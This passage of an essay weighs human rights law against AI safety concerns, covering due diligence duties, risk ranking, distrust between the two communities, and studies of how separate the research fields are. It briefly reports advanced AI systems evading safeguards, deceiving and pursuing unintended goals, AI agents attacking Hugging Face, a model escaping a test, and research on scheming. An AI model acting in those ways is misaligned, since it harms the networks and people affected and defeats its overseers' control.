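Nobody can draw up a similar budget for AI. The computing thresholds in EU and Californian law are based on the amount of computation used to train a model, which is at best a rough guide to what the model can do. They do not show how much closer another training run brings a catastrophe. The International AI Safety Report, first published by about 100 experts in January 2025, found that researchers disagreed greatly about how likely people were to lose control of AI. The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI only in August 2025, whereas the climate panel dates from 1988. Climate scientists also study a physical system whose basic laws do not change, while an assessment of AI may be made out of date by a new model before a court reads it.

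For some dangers, though, there is already considerable evidence. The Tribune's *At a watershed moment for AI* reports that Türk, in his September 2026 statement, said recent events had shown advanced systems getting around safeguards, using deception and pursuing objectives in ways their developers had not anticipated. After the attack on Hugging Face, a government can hardly claim that it could not foresee an agent trained in hacking breaking into the wrong network. It is less clear that such an agent would shut down a water supply, and much less clear that one would permanently escape human control.

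A human rights lawyer can use this difference to argue that a state should require laboratories to contain their agents, report incidents and admit outside testers, without having to persuade a court that AI may cause extinction. The foreseeable danger of attacks on essential services is enough, and the same measures would give some protection against a worse outcome. This argument would not support a moratorium on frontier AI, because a court would want evidence that lesser measures could not work before ordering one.

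### People not yet born

Human rights treaties were written mainly for living people, although lawyers have begun to extend them to people not yet born. The UN Human Rights Committee counts climate change and environmental damage among the most serious threats to the right to life of present and future generations.

The most developed text on the subject is the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations, which a group of legal and human rights experts adopted in February 2023. Under the principles, states and companies have duties to people who do not yet exist, including to prevent foreseeable harm and take precautions. The experts presented the principles as a clarification of existing law, but states neither negotiated nor signed them, so nobody can sue over a breach of the principles themselves. Their influence depends on whether judges and treaty bodies adopt the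 reasoning, as they sometimes have with earlier expert texts.

The principles define future generations as those that do not exist yet but will exist and inherit the Earth. If humanity died out, there would be no such generations, and it is unclear whose rights their absence would violate. The principles therefore protect people more clearly against inheriting a ruined or tyrannical world than against never being born.

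Longtermists would see this as a large gap, because they think the loss of future generations is most of what is at stake in extinction. A human rights organisation does not need to fill the gap, because extinction would also kill everyone alive at the time, and that would be reason enough to prevent it under any reading of the right to life.

### Ranking a certain harm against an unlikely one

Companies have their own duty of human rights due diligence, which covers harm they might cause as well as harm they have caused. UN Global Compact's *Digital and Emerging Technologies and Human Rights* (2026) says that all companies have this responsibility, particularly when they design, deploy or adopt digital technologies. A company that cannot address every harm at once should start with the most severe, or with those that delay would make irreparable.

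Under the UN Guiding Principles, the severity of a harm depends on its scale (how grave it is for each person), its scope (how many people it affects) and its irremediability (the limits on restoring victims to their previous position). Likelihood is a secondary consideration, and under guidance from the UN human rights office, a low probability does not by itself justify giving a very severe harm low priority.

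An example with invented figures shows how this differs from the expected-value reasoning common among AI safety researchers. Suppose a company sells a government a system for checking benefit claims, and also makes an AI agent that helps run power and water networks. In harm A, the benefits system is certain to wrongly accuse 26,000 families, each with three members. In harm B, there is a 1 per cent chance that the agent will fail and 10 million people will lose essential services.

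| | Harm A: benefits system | Harm B: loss of services |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Certain | 1 per cent |
| Expected number of people affected | 78,000 | 100,000 |
| Scale | Debt, false accusation, perhaps the loss of a home | From inconvenience to death, depending on how long it lasts |
| Scope | 78,000 people | 10 million people |
| Irremediability | Money can be repaid, but lost years and broken families cannot be restored | Services can resume, but the dead cannot be brought back |

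B ranks slightly ahead of A by expected number of people affected. If the average family had four members instead of three, A would affect 104,000 people and rank first. The ranking depends even more on the probability of B. With three members per family, the two harms are equal when B has a 0.78 per cent chance. B's expected number would fall to 10,000 if the chance were 0.1 per cent and rise to a million if it were 10 per cent. Nobody has a record of such failures that would show which of these probabilities is right.

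If the services would be gone for weeks, B ranks first by severity, because people would die and far more people would be affected. This holds whether the probability is 0.1 or 10 per cent. If the services would be gone for an afternoon, the ranking is less clear, because A would be much worse for each person and harder to repair, while B would still affect far more people. The Guiding Principles contain no formula for weighing scale against scope, so a company would have to use its judgement, and the certainty of A would be a good reason to deal with it first.

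The methods differ because they have different purposes. Counting expected victims is meant to prevent as much harm as possible overall, so only the number of people and the probability matter. The severity test is meant to stop a company from neglecting a grave harm because it is rare or has few victims. That makes the test more useful when nobody knows the probability, but also easier to abuse, because anyone can imagine a worse catastrophe. Without some minimum likelihood, a catastrophe with a one-in-a-billion chance of happening could take priority over an injustice that is certain.

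Simply counting expected victims treats a death the same as an hour without heating. It also leaves out who is affected. If the benefits system accused mainly foreign families, that would be discrimination, and the company could not excuse it by pointing to a larger number of people at risk elsewhere.

Neither ranking reflects how much the company can achieve. Suppose a year's work could either correct the benefits system completely or reduce the probability of B from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent. The first would spare 78,000 people and the second an expected 10,000, so even someone who cared only about numbers should start with A. Careful effective altruists take this into account, and a human rights organisation would have to do the same when deciding where to put its staff. The ranking also sets only the order of work, because under the Guiding Principles the company must deal with both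 harms. It must also help to provide a remedy for any families it has already wronged.

### The UN human rights office's report of June 2026

The Guiding Principles' due diligence standard applies to companies. In a June 2026 report, the UN human rights office set out what due diligence requires of states that use or regulate AI. The office submitted the report under *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2025), a resolution the UN Human Rights Council adopted without a vote.

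The legal argument is that AI needs no new category of duty. In *State Obligations in the Digital Age*, a commentary on the report, García Salamanca explains that the office starts from old international cases about cross-border harm. It relies most on an advisory opinion on the climate emergency, which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights adopted in May 2025. The office takes from that opinion a demanding form of due diligence, based on the best available science, that includes risk assessment, independent monitoring and access to remedies. It holds that states have this duty whenever harm is foreseeable. Since scientists have already documented bias and errors in automated decisions, a government cannot claim to be unaware of them.

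The recommendations cover AI systems from their design to complaints by people they have harmed. CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* reports that states should require human rights impact assessments and independent audits, and regulate everyone in the supply chain, including developers, data brokers and infrastructure providers. When a public body buys a system, the contract should contain human rights safeguards. Once the system is in use, the authorities should monitor its effects, list it in a public register and let people contest its decisions before a human. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre adds that states should remove legal barriers to justice, such as excessive claims of trade secrecy.

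The office says a state should not deploy a system, or should prohibit its use altogether, if the state cannot effectively reduce the risks. It names law enforcement, border control, welfare and military applications as areas where this may be necessary. García Salamanca reads the report as shifting the burden of proof, so that a state would have to show that a system is safe instead of the people affected having to prove harm. He also notes that the office proposes no binding mechanism to make states comply. The office offers only advice to governments that lack the will or the expertise to assess their systems.

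The report covers frontier models, though mostly by implication. The duty to regulate developers applies to those who build the most capable models, and the office discusses agents that act autonomously and interact with one another. But the published accounts of the report mention no separate requirements for frontier laboratories, and the areas it treats as high-risk are all uses of AI. Those areas would include the Dutch risk model, but not a general-purpose model that breaks out of a test, because nobody has yet put it to any of those uses.

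Assessments during development could fill this gap if assessors looked not only for bias and invasions of privacy but also for signs that a model evades control. Few human rights bodies have the skills to do this.

Other UN work leaves a similar gap. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) applies the Guiding Principles to governments and companies that buy AI without developing it. The report mainly concerns systems built for specific tasks, although the group notes that human rights duties apply at every stage of a system's life. The group also warns of exemptions in binding law. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first international treaty on the subject, exempts national security and lets each state decide how far to apply its measures to private companies.

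Three months after the June report, Türk addressed frontier developers more directly. The Tribune reports that he asked them to include agreed safety standards in their human rights due diligence, monitor their models' behaviour automatically, and share what they learned from incidents. This would make a failure to contain an agent a human rights failure as well as a technical one. Until there are agreed standards, however, a company could claim to comply by following its own.

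### Doubts about the framework

Some scholars doubt that lawyers can extend human rights law far enough to cope with advanced AI, which the discussion so far has assumed. Liu, a legal scholar, argued in 2021 that familiar problems, such as algorithmic discrimination, are the easiest because human rights lawyers already recognise them as problems. He was more worried about harms that nobody has identified, which arise because AI changes what people and institutions can do.

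Liu worries that some convincing ways of understanding AI leave no room for a human rights response. A lawyer who sees a model as a tool can ask who used it and against whom. If AI is better understood as part of people's surroundings, like the layout of a city, that question may have no answer. Liu gives the example of the low bridges that Robert Moses built over roads on Long Island. In the usual account, which historians dispute, buses could not pass under them, so poorer New Yorkers could not easily reach the beaches, even though no official turned them away.

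AI could narrow people's choices in the same way. Most people might come to rely on AI agents to find work, read the news and deal with the authorities, and the agents might gradually steer them towards whatever suits the agents' makers. Each recommendation might be harmless, and each user might agree to it. After twenty years, people could have lost much of their influence over their own society without any event that a court would recognise as a violation. Safety researchers would class this as a systemic risk, and it fits human rights law less well than a sudden blackout does.

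Liu also draws on a distinction between injury, which the law recognises, and damage, which it does not. Thresholds such as the one in *Osman* help determine whether a harm counts as injury. He recommends that scholars deliberately adopt descriptions of AI that exclude a human rights response, to find the problems that most need a different one. He also wants to end what he calls the monopoly of human rights over how people address suffering, so that other safeguards can cover harms that human rights law misses.

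The strongest reply to Liu came three years later, when the European Court of Human Rights found a violation in a case about climate change, a diffuse danger. The judges treated the European convention as they long had, as a living instrument to be interpreted in the light of present conditions. The reply is only partial, because scientists had spent decades describing the danger before the judges acted. The case shows that human rights law can respond to a harm once others have identified it, but not that human rights lawyers would have found the harm themselves, which is what worries Liu.

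The sociologist Austin Choi-Fitzpatrick raised a broader doubt in his essay *Disruption and Emergence*. As a thought experiment, he asked readers to suppose that existing norms and institutions, from protest movements to courts and the UN, will prove inadequate to the changes that technology, the climate and shifts in world power are bringing. The human rights movement would then need new goals, tools and allies, and might become unrecognisable. He allowed that the institutions might cope.

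Dawes replied in *The future of human rights* (2024) that Choi-Fitzpatrick had greatly understated the danger, and that it took far more imagination to believe in the existing institutions than to believe they would fail. His main evidence was the 2021 climate conference in Glasgow, which he attended as a delegate. He described how India and China forced the other countries to weaken a pledge to phase out coal at the last moment. The failure of talks on autonomous weapons a few weeks later strengthened his view. He also argued that such crises make each other worse, so institutions that can barely handle one have little chance with several at once.

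These examples show that governments often refuse to act, which is a different problem from the one Liu describes. The delegates in Glasgow knew the harm coal was causing. Better concepts would not have changed India's or China's interest in burning it, and a new kind of human rights movement would face the same governments.

Dawes still did not want to give up on the existing institutions. He compared people who work through them to those who handed out cloth masks during the Covid pandemic, which saved lives but did not end the pandemic. He compared Choi-Fitzpatrick to someone dreaming of a vaccine, and thought the two kinds of work complement each other. He also suggested that confidence in human rights institutions helps make them effective and that despair weakens them. This is partly true, since a court has more power when governments expect others to obey it. But confidence can also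 lead people to rely on an institution for protection it cannot give.

Dawes's most concrete hope was a proposal to make ecocide, meaning severe environmental damage that is also widespread or lasting, a crime before the International Criminal Court. The court can prosecute the people who run companies, though not the companies themselves. Dawes expected a formal proposal alone to make oil companies change their plans. Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa made one in September 2024. Global fossil fuel emissions have kept rising since then, though they might have risen faster without the proposal. A similar crime for recklessly releasing a dangerous AI system would let prosecutors hold a specific person responsible, but it would be hard to enforce against the leading laboratories because neither the United States nor China belongs to the court.

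## Distrust over funding, philosophy and access

A human rights lawyer and an AI safety researcher can want the same law, such as one requiring AI laboratories to report serious incidents, and still refuse to campaign for it together because neither trusts the other's motives. Some of this distrust rests on facts anyone can check, such as who pays for an organisation's work. Much of the rest comes from what people infer from those facts about each other's beliefs and whose interests they serve.

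### Access Now and effective altruism

Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, has called for enforceable AI rules grounded in human rights since 2018. Its *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance* (2024) first presents industry lobbying and the exemptions in new AI laws for policing, migration and national security as threats to that effort. It then describes a "more complex" threat, the growing influence of people and organisations aligned with effective altruism.

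Access Now says that these groups, which often have "future" in their names, take a "radically utilitarian" approach that conflicts with human rights, and that they draw public attention from real harms to speculative risks. It adds that some groups at the fringes have links to racist and eugenicist philosophies.

AI safety's ties to effective altruism are well documented. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that donors close to the movement dominate the funding of AI safety, including the programmes that train new researchers. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, the largest of these donors. The article gives METR as an example of how closely connected the field is. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier laboratories, and it has hired former employees of the movement's funders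 and recruiters. The people Transformer interviewed generally thought their colleagues handled such conflicts of interest in good faith. But METR also investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and someone who distrusts this network could reasonably want an investigator from outside it to check the findings.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) argues that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", whose members share values and ways of producing knowledge. The paper describes how online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions sustain this community. A computer science student might encounter its ideas in a campus reading group, take a job at an AI company because of them, and keep reading safety papers on the same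 forums. Money that the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried committed in 2022, before his exchange went bankrupt and his fraud came to light, also helped the community grow.

None of this shows that the community's claims about AI are false, or that its donors dictate them. Transformer published its criticism of the field while getting most of its funding from the field's largest donor. Access Now does not name any organisation to support its charge about eugenics, so readers cannot check it. It also dismisses "science fiction risks that will never materialize", but that confident forecast is no easier to prove than the ones it rejects.

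### Longtermism and the claims of living people

The charge of radical utilitarianism is mostly about longtermism. Longtermists start from a claim that many human rights lawyers would accept, that a person's life matters no less because she will live five hundred years from now. They add that the future could contain vastly more people than the present, and that extinction would prevent all those lives. If so, even a slight reduction in the risk of extinction could do more good than almost anything done for people alive today.

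The philosopher Nick Bostrom put numbers on this. In a passage quoted by TRT World, he valued cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point at no less than ten billion human lives. Such a cut lowers the risk by one in 100 million, so his figure assumes that the future could hold at least 10¹⁸ lives:

10¹⁸ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10¹⁰ lives

Suppose a donor could either make that cut or save a million people for certain. On this calculation the cut is worth ten thousand times as much, so the donor should make it rather than save the million people.

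Human rights work differently because each of those million people has her own claim, which does not shrink as the number of possible future people grows. Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, complains that longtermists would regret the deaths of eight billion people in an AI catastrophe less than the trillions of future births it would prevent. Torres concludes that their reasoning permits neglecting or even harming people alive now.

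Neglect and harm need separate answers. A donor who funds AI safety research rather than legal aid violates nobody's rights, but a government that stopped paying disability benefits to fund the research probably would. Some longtermists accept limits on doing harm. William MacAskill, one of the best-known longtermists, wrote in 2022 that doing harm is plausibly wrong even when it would bring about the best outcome.

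In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan defends longtermists against Torres. Climate policy also asks living people to make sacrifices for people not yet born, and few human rights organisations object to it. Large effective altruist funders divide their money between present and future people. Brennan also points out that people who worry about AI generally expect it to become dangerous within decades, and are not devoting their lives to a one-in-a-billion chance. On this view, the disagreement with Torres is about facts, and philosophy "doesn't really enter into it".

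People can worry about AI without being longtermists, but the philosophy matters when the chance of catastrophe is tiny or when reducing it would hurt someone. Brennan admits that longtermists struggle to say when they would stop following their own arguments, which they call "getting off the crazy train". Human rights provide one stopping point because they rule out certain acts however large the expected benefit. They are less helpful to a donor choosing between two good causes.

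Some people in AI safety share this distrust. Holly Elmore, who founded the American branch of the campaign group PauseAI, told an interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) that longtermism was developed "basically so that AI safety could be the most important cause", though this is her guess about other people's motives.

### The TESCREAL critique

In 2024 Torres and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), published a broader critique in the journal First Monday. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven related ideologies. Transhumanists want to enhance human beings with technology, and extropians and cosmists want to settle space and create new kinds of minds. Singularitarians expect a superhuman intelligence fairly soon, and rationalists belong to a community that tries to improve people's reasoning. The other two ideologies are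 effective altruism and longtermism.

Gebru and Torres first argue that engineers can test a system built for a particular purpose against that purpose, but nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, because its makers have not defined what it should do. They then ask why so many organisations pursue artificial general intelligence anyway. Their answer, as DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces it, is that the values behind this pursuit go back to Anglo-American eugenics.

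The biologist Julian Huxley is part of the historical link between eugenics and transhumanism. He popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and later became president of the British Eugenics Society. Early eugenicists tried to improve the population by controlling who had children. Gebru and Torres describe a second wave of eugenics, whose supporters hoped to improve human beings through genetic engineering and other new technologies. They see the TESCREAL ideologies as a continuation of this second wave. They also argue that companies use the language of safety and of benefiting humanity to escape responsibility for harming marginalised groups. The critique has reached human rights readers partly through *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary by a human rights consultant.

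Brennan objects that the acronym presents separate beliefs as a single creed. An effective altruist may worry about advanced AI without wanting to settle space or live forever. Gebru and Torres apply the acronym to both Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marc Andreessen, though Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop indefinitely and Andreessen, a venture capitalist, thinks delaying it leads to deaths. Brennan still finds the idea somewhat useful because the two men share assumptions that would surprise an outsider, much as Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections. Gebru and Torres partly anticipate Brennan's objection. According to a summary by Globaia, they do not claim that everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views, and they say many people working on AI are unaware of the connection.

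The critique offers little evidence of what any particular safety researcher believes, which a human rights organisation needs to know when choosing a partner. The origin of an idea also does not settle whether it is right. Marie Stopes, who opened Britain's first birth control clinic, was a eugenicist, but that is no argument against contraception today. The history would matter if eugenic ideas still influenced the work, for example if a group valued future people according to their intelligence. Transformer notes that LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers publish, hosts posts on "techno-eugenics". These posts show what the forum tolerates, but a test of whether a model deceives its developers does not depend on them. The critique's argument about engineering, the part regulators could most easily use, does not depend on the history either.

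### Who was at the summits

Shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, more than 100 civil society organisations called it "a missed opportunity" in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* lists Amnesty International, Privacy International and Liberty among the signatories, along with trade union federations representing hundreds of millions of workers. The signatories objected that the summit focused on remote existential risks while people were already losing their jobs to algorithmic decisions or facing unfair loan assessments because of their postcode. They also objected that the companies building frontier systems were helping to shape the rules.

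According to the letter, the communities and workers most affected by AI had no representation, and the government had involved civil society groups only selectively. The second complaint is rightly milder, because the government's list of participants included Mozilla, which had signed the letter, and the AI Now Institute, which is known for its work on present harms. But Katy Bell of the Trades Union Congress, which helped coordinate the letter, said the government had shut out unions.

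Sunak said people need not lose sleep over existential risk yet, but that the consequences would be serious enough to justify the summit's focus. In the same speech he said Britain would not rush to regulate AI, because it could not write sensible laws for something it did not fully understand. Anyone who already suspected that talk of extinction helped companies avoid regulation would have seen this as support for that view, though a cautious government might also say the same thing sincerely.

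*Beyond AI Safety Narratives*, a 2024 Just Security essay by human rights advocates, argues that the debate about AI risk leaves out the people whom AI affects most, such as migrants and disabled people. The advocates want developers to be required to consult these groups throughout a system's life, and the groups to have the information, training and money to take part. This is a better standard than counting invitations, because people who haven't seen the documents can contribute very little to a meeting. The advocates call AI safety, as people then used the term, a distraction from AI's unequal effects. But they also complain that civil society is so busy reacting to immediate problems that it has little room to imagine other futures. For some rights groups, then, the obstacle to long-term work is partly a lack of time.

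One reader of Transformer commented that giving priority to the people most affected makes no sense for extinction, which would affect everyone. That is true of extinction itself, but the measures against it could affect some people much more than others, as could lesser disasters that might come first.

The next summits, France's AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and India's AI Impact Summit a year later, had broader agendas and dropped "safety" from their titles. The French organisers consulted the public and civil society groups beforehand, and the Paris declaration referred to human rights and inclusive AI, though Britain and the United States did not sign it. This time the complaint came from the AI safety side, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic called Paris a missed opportunity because it had focused too little on the growing security risks. In India, Türk could make the case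 for human rights himself.

These changes show that present harms gained a place on the agenda. They are much weaker evidence that affected people gained influence, since a High Commissioner's speech does not give workers or benefit claimants a say in drafting the text. A host government can also add employment and inclusion to the programme and still settle the outcome with companies and other governments.

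### Why AI safety groups keep their distance

When people in AI safety explain why they keep away from other movements, they are usually talking about AI ethics or the political left, and they seldom name human rights organisations. Their most common reason is fear that the issue will become partisan, especially in the United States. By June 2024, the Axios headline *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) described this as having already happened.

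*Preventing AI safety politicization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises the movement to keep a "neutral relationship" with AI ethics, neither joining it nor appearing to oppose it. The author, who admits to not being an expert on politicisation, describes AI ethics as "left-coded" and fears that one American party might reject safety measures on principle, and that the laws needed to prevent a catastrophe might then never pass.

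A 2026 post on LessWrong, *AI safety can't afford a second cause*, compares the AI safety movement to an astronomer who discovers an asteroid that may hit the Earth and then spends her spare time commenting on housing policy. Her audience starts to wonder whether she believes in the asteroid. The post argues that climate campaigners made this mistake by taking up so many other left-wing causes, which helped the fossil fuel companies that had spent decades portraying climate change as a left-wing cause.

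The advice is reasonable for a researcher's opinions on housing, but it fits human rights less well. AI systems carry out wrongful surveillance and make unaccountable decisions, so these harms are hardly a separate cause. One commenter on the post argued that avoiding the left had led safety-minded people to join AI companies that then raced each other, when they might have opposed those companies from outside. Another doubted this, saying that most people at the laboratories are apolitical and simply enjoy the work.

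Efforts to win over conservatives can also drive rights groups away. Humans First, an organisation that campaigns on AI safety, recruited Amy Kremer in 2026 to reach them, and in April she became its chair. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* describes her as a leading denier of the 2020 election results. She helped obtain the permit for the rally before the attack on the US Capitol, though she took no part in the attack. Spitfire News criticised a Humans First organiser for praising the AI proposals of Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator. It reported that Blackburn had strongly implied that the real aim of her child safety bill was to limit what children could read online about LGBTQ people. A group that defends freedom of expression or LGBTQ rights would find that hard to overlook, even if it agreed with Humans First about frontier models.

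Some safety advocates also doubt that their critics follow the technical evidence. A commenter on the LessWrong post wrote that the left regards AI as a scam and does not believe it works. This is far too sweeping a description of human rights organisations, especially since Türk's speech of September 2026, but Access Now's certainty that some risks will never materialise partly supports it.

The evidence was also weaker in the past than some safety researchers implied. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. They were not a representative sample, and the interviewer did not raise every topic with everyone. Nine of them thought the field had relied too heavily on abstract theoretical arguments. Evan Hubinger, one of the experts, replied that theory had been the best available option until there were capable models to experiment on.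 That is a fair defence of the researchers, but it also means that outsiders had good reason to be unconvinced at the time.

Experiments have become much more common since, but outsiders still have reason for caution. Transformer reports that many safety researchers publish on forums or as preprints because peer review is too slow for them. It also quotes a paper on scheming, the suspected tendency of some models to pursue hidden aims. The paper warns that a small, close-knit set of authors produces most of the research, and compares them to the researchers who read too much language into the behaviour of apes some fifty years ago. It calls for more rigorous research on scheming, not for less of it.

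Ties to AI companies also create a practical barrier between safety researchers and human rights organisations. Many safety researchers work at the companies or need access to their models, and hope to make the companies more careful from within. They could lose that access if they publicly joined a campaign or lawsuit against a company. Three of the 17 experts thought the field too cosy with the leading companies. *Big Picture AI Safety* notes that some researchers are under contracts that limit what they may say about a former employer, in some cases for life. One expert, Daniel Filan, said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect that something had gone wrong, but he still thought that a movement needs some people inside and some outside.

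The field's social base is narrow too. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published by Transformer in April 2026, describes a protest outside Anthropic's office the previous month that drew at most a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. For years the movement had preferred private meetings with executives and officials to public campaigning, partly because it feared that publicity would start a race to build superintelligence. It also feared that if it took up everyday concerns such as jobs and surveillance, legislators would drop existential risk. This is the reverse of the argument that existential risk distracts from present harms, and it needs the same kind of evidence.

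The little evidence there is suggests the opposite. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a randomised trial by the Social Change Lab in March 2026. The researchers had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and then measured how willing they were to act. Extinction motivated people least, with a score of 14 out of 100. The trial did not test whether people went on to act, or what legislators do, but it suggests that a movement that talks only about extinction loses potential supporters. Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, warns that a mass movement would have to rely on very simple claims and could not campaign for carefully designed policies.

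Eight of the 17 experts called the field too insular, and two of them said many colleagues had been too quick to dismiss AI ethics. Another, Richard Ngo, thought the field was too inclined to seek power by raising large sums, placing people in governments and companies, and keeping information secret. He said outsiders find it hard to tell whether such a movement is sincere, because people who simply wanted power would do much the same. His explanation of the distrust is more useful than the TESCREAL critique because it is based on conduct the field could change.

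### The call for a slowdown

Transformer uses the term "safety-washing" for the way AI company leaders warn that powerful models could be catastrophic, present themselves as the responsible builders, and conclude that they must build them quickly before someone less responsible does. TRT World reports a related complaint from DAIR about the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that companies slow development because of the danger. His proposal weakens the claim that warnings of catastrophe are merely marketing, since a company that only wants to advertise its next model does not normally suggest releasing it later.

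It does less to address the suspicion that companies want to set the terms of their own regulation. If every company slowed down equally, those already ahead would stay ahead. China's Global Times suspected Amodei of protecting America's lead, and smaller companies could suspect him of protecting Anthropic's.

People who suspect AI companies' motives should decide in advance what would count as evidence of sincerity. If they regard both racing and slowing down as self-serving, their suspicion cannot be disproved. Reasonable tests would be whether a company slows down when its rivals do not, whether it lets independent inspectors publish what they find, and whether it supports binding laws that would cost it money. OpenAI's decision in September to stop a training run only partly meets the first test. The company gave something up, but it was responding to a failure of its own safeguards.

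Safety organisations outside the companies cannot wait for the companies to pass such tests, because critics often judge these organisations by who they associate with. Adam Gleave, founder of the safety research organisation FAR.AI, wanted more people in the field to be independent of corporate interests and willing to criticise companies that do too little.

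## How separate the two research fields are, and where their words differ

Working together may build trust between people who distrust each other's motives. Two studies of thousands of papers measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers collaborate. Both found the fields largely separate, though their headline figures probably exaggerate the gap. Neither covers human rights organisations.

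### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from twelve computer science conferences between 2020 and 2025. They listed 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking" and "loss of control", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias" and "human rights". They then used a language model to check the title and abstract of each paper that matched at least one term, and to remove papers that were mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

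The same terms determined whether a paper was labelled safety, ethics or, if it matched terms from both sets, mixed. There were 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and only 609 mixed ones. Authors got their labels from their papers in the same way.

Roytburg and Miller then built a network by linking any two authors who had written a paper together. They left out everyone with only one paper in the collection, which reduced the network to 4,564 people. In this network, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between researchers in the same field. If researchers chose co-authors regardless of field, the figure would be about half, since the two fields are similar in size.

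However, just over half of the 4,564 authors were mixed, and the 83.1 per cent does not seem to count them as a separate group. The study also reports that 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers' were within their own field. These two figures give 83.1 per cent overall if every author belongs to one field or the other. Roytburg and Miller therefore seem either to have left out the mixed authors, in which case the 83.1 per cent describes only the specialists, or to have assigned each of them to a field.

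Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety researchers and ethics researchers to see who connects the fields. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors, about 46 people, were on 58 per cent of these chains, and the best-connected 5 per cent were on 88 per cent. In the abstract, they give a similar figure for papers, 5 per cent of which account for more than 85 per cent of the connections. They conclude that contact between the fields is fragile because it depends on so few people.

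Their own check weakens this conclusion. When they randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the same authors, the top 1 per cent were still on 53 per cent of the chains and the top 5 per cent on 86 per cent. The whole network depends on a few prolific people, and the links between the two fields depend on them only slightly more.

The distances between researchers also show a modest gap. Chains of five steps or fewer connected 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were shuffled. But such chains connected only 15 per cent of pairs of ethics researchers, so ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another.

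Co-authorship is a narrow measure of contact, because people can read and use each other's work without writing together. The study also leaves out journals and preprints, and many safety researchers publish mainly preprints. Its field labels depend on vocabulary, so two people who study the same problem in different words can end up in different fields.

### Whether papers discuss the other field

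Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined what AI ethics and AI safety papers say about each other's field. They collected 1,775 ethics papers from the two main AI ethics conferences, going back to 2018. Since no peer-reviewed conference deals only with AI safety, they added work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints, to an existing collection of safety papers, for a total of 1,780 papers. The collection ends in July 2025.

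They distinguish four stances towards the divide. To sort the papers, they had GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, score each one from 1 to 4 on how directly it engages with the other field's positions and on how far it combines the two fields' ideas. They counted scores of 3 and 4 as high. The table leaves out 19 papers whose full text was unavailable.

| Stance | Engages | Combines | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
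|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement: leaves the other field's positions aside | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence: includes both sets of concerns without discussing the tensions | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging: discusses the disagreements and looks for shared problems | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation: tries to discredit the other field | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

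Low scores cannot establish that anyone deliberately refused to discuss the tensions, which is how Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement. A paper on errors in image recognition may leave out ethics because its subject is narrow. The share of papers that never refer to the other field is more informative. It is 75 per cent for ethics papers and 60 per cent for safety papers. Open hostility is rare on both sides, though ethics papers are over four times as likely to show it.

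The scores are also somewhat uncertain. The researchers scored 272 papers themselves, and their agreement with the model was at first only moderate (0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining ideas, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their own scores, so the higher figures are not a fully independent check.

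The fields share more subjects than these stances suggest. Researchers in both study how to explain a model's decisions, whether standard tests are reliable, where training data comes from, how systems fail when conditions change, and how people misuse them. But they often ask different questions about the same subject. On explanations, an ethics researcher may ask whether someone refused a loan receives a reason she can act on, while a safety researcher examines a model's internal workings to monitor and control it. Other subjects belong almost entirely to one field, such as facial recognition and the right to challenge automated decisions in ethics, or collusion between AI agents and systems that improve themselves in safety.

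The two fields engage with each other most directly on which values an AI system should have. Moral reasoning is a subject of about 30 per cent of the bridging papers and 31 per cent of the confrontational ones, compared with 10 per cent of the disengaged papers. None of the 91 bridging and confrontational papers deals with making models robust against errors and attacks, which is the subject of a fifth of the disengaged papers.

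Researchers' descriptions of themselves suggest less division. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics and interviewed 17 of them. Of the 93, 77 identified with more than one of four research areas (technical, sociotechnical, governance and normative). Technical researchers collaborated least across disciplines. The survey recruited mainly through a conference that exists to bring safety and ethics together, so its participants were probably more open to the other field than most researchers are.

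### What this says about human rights organisations

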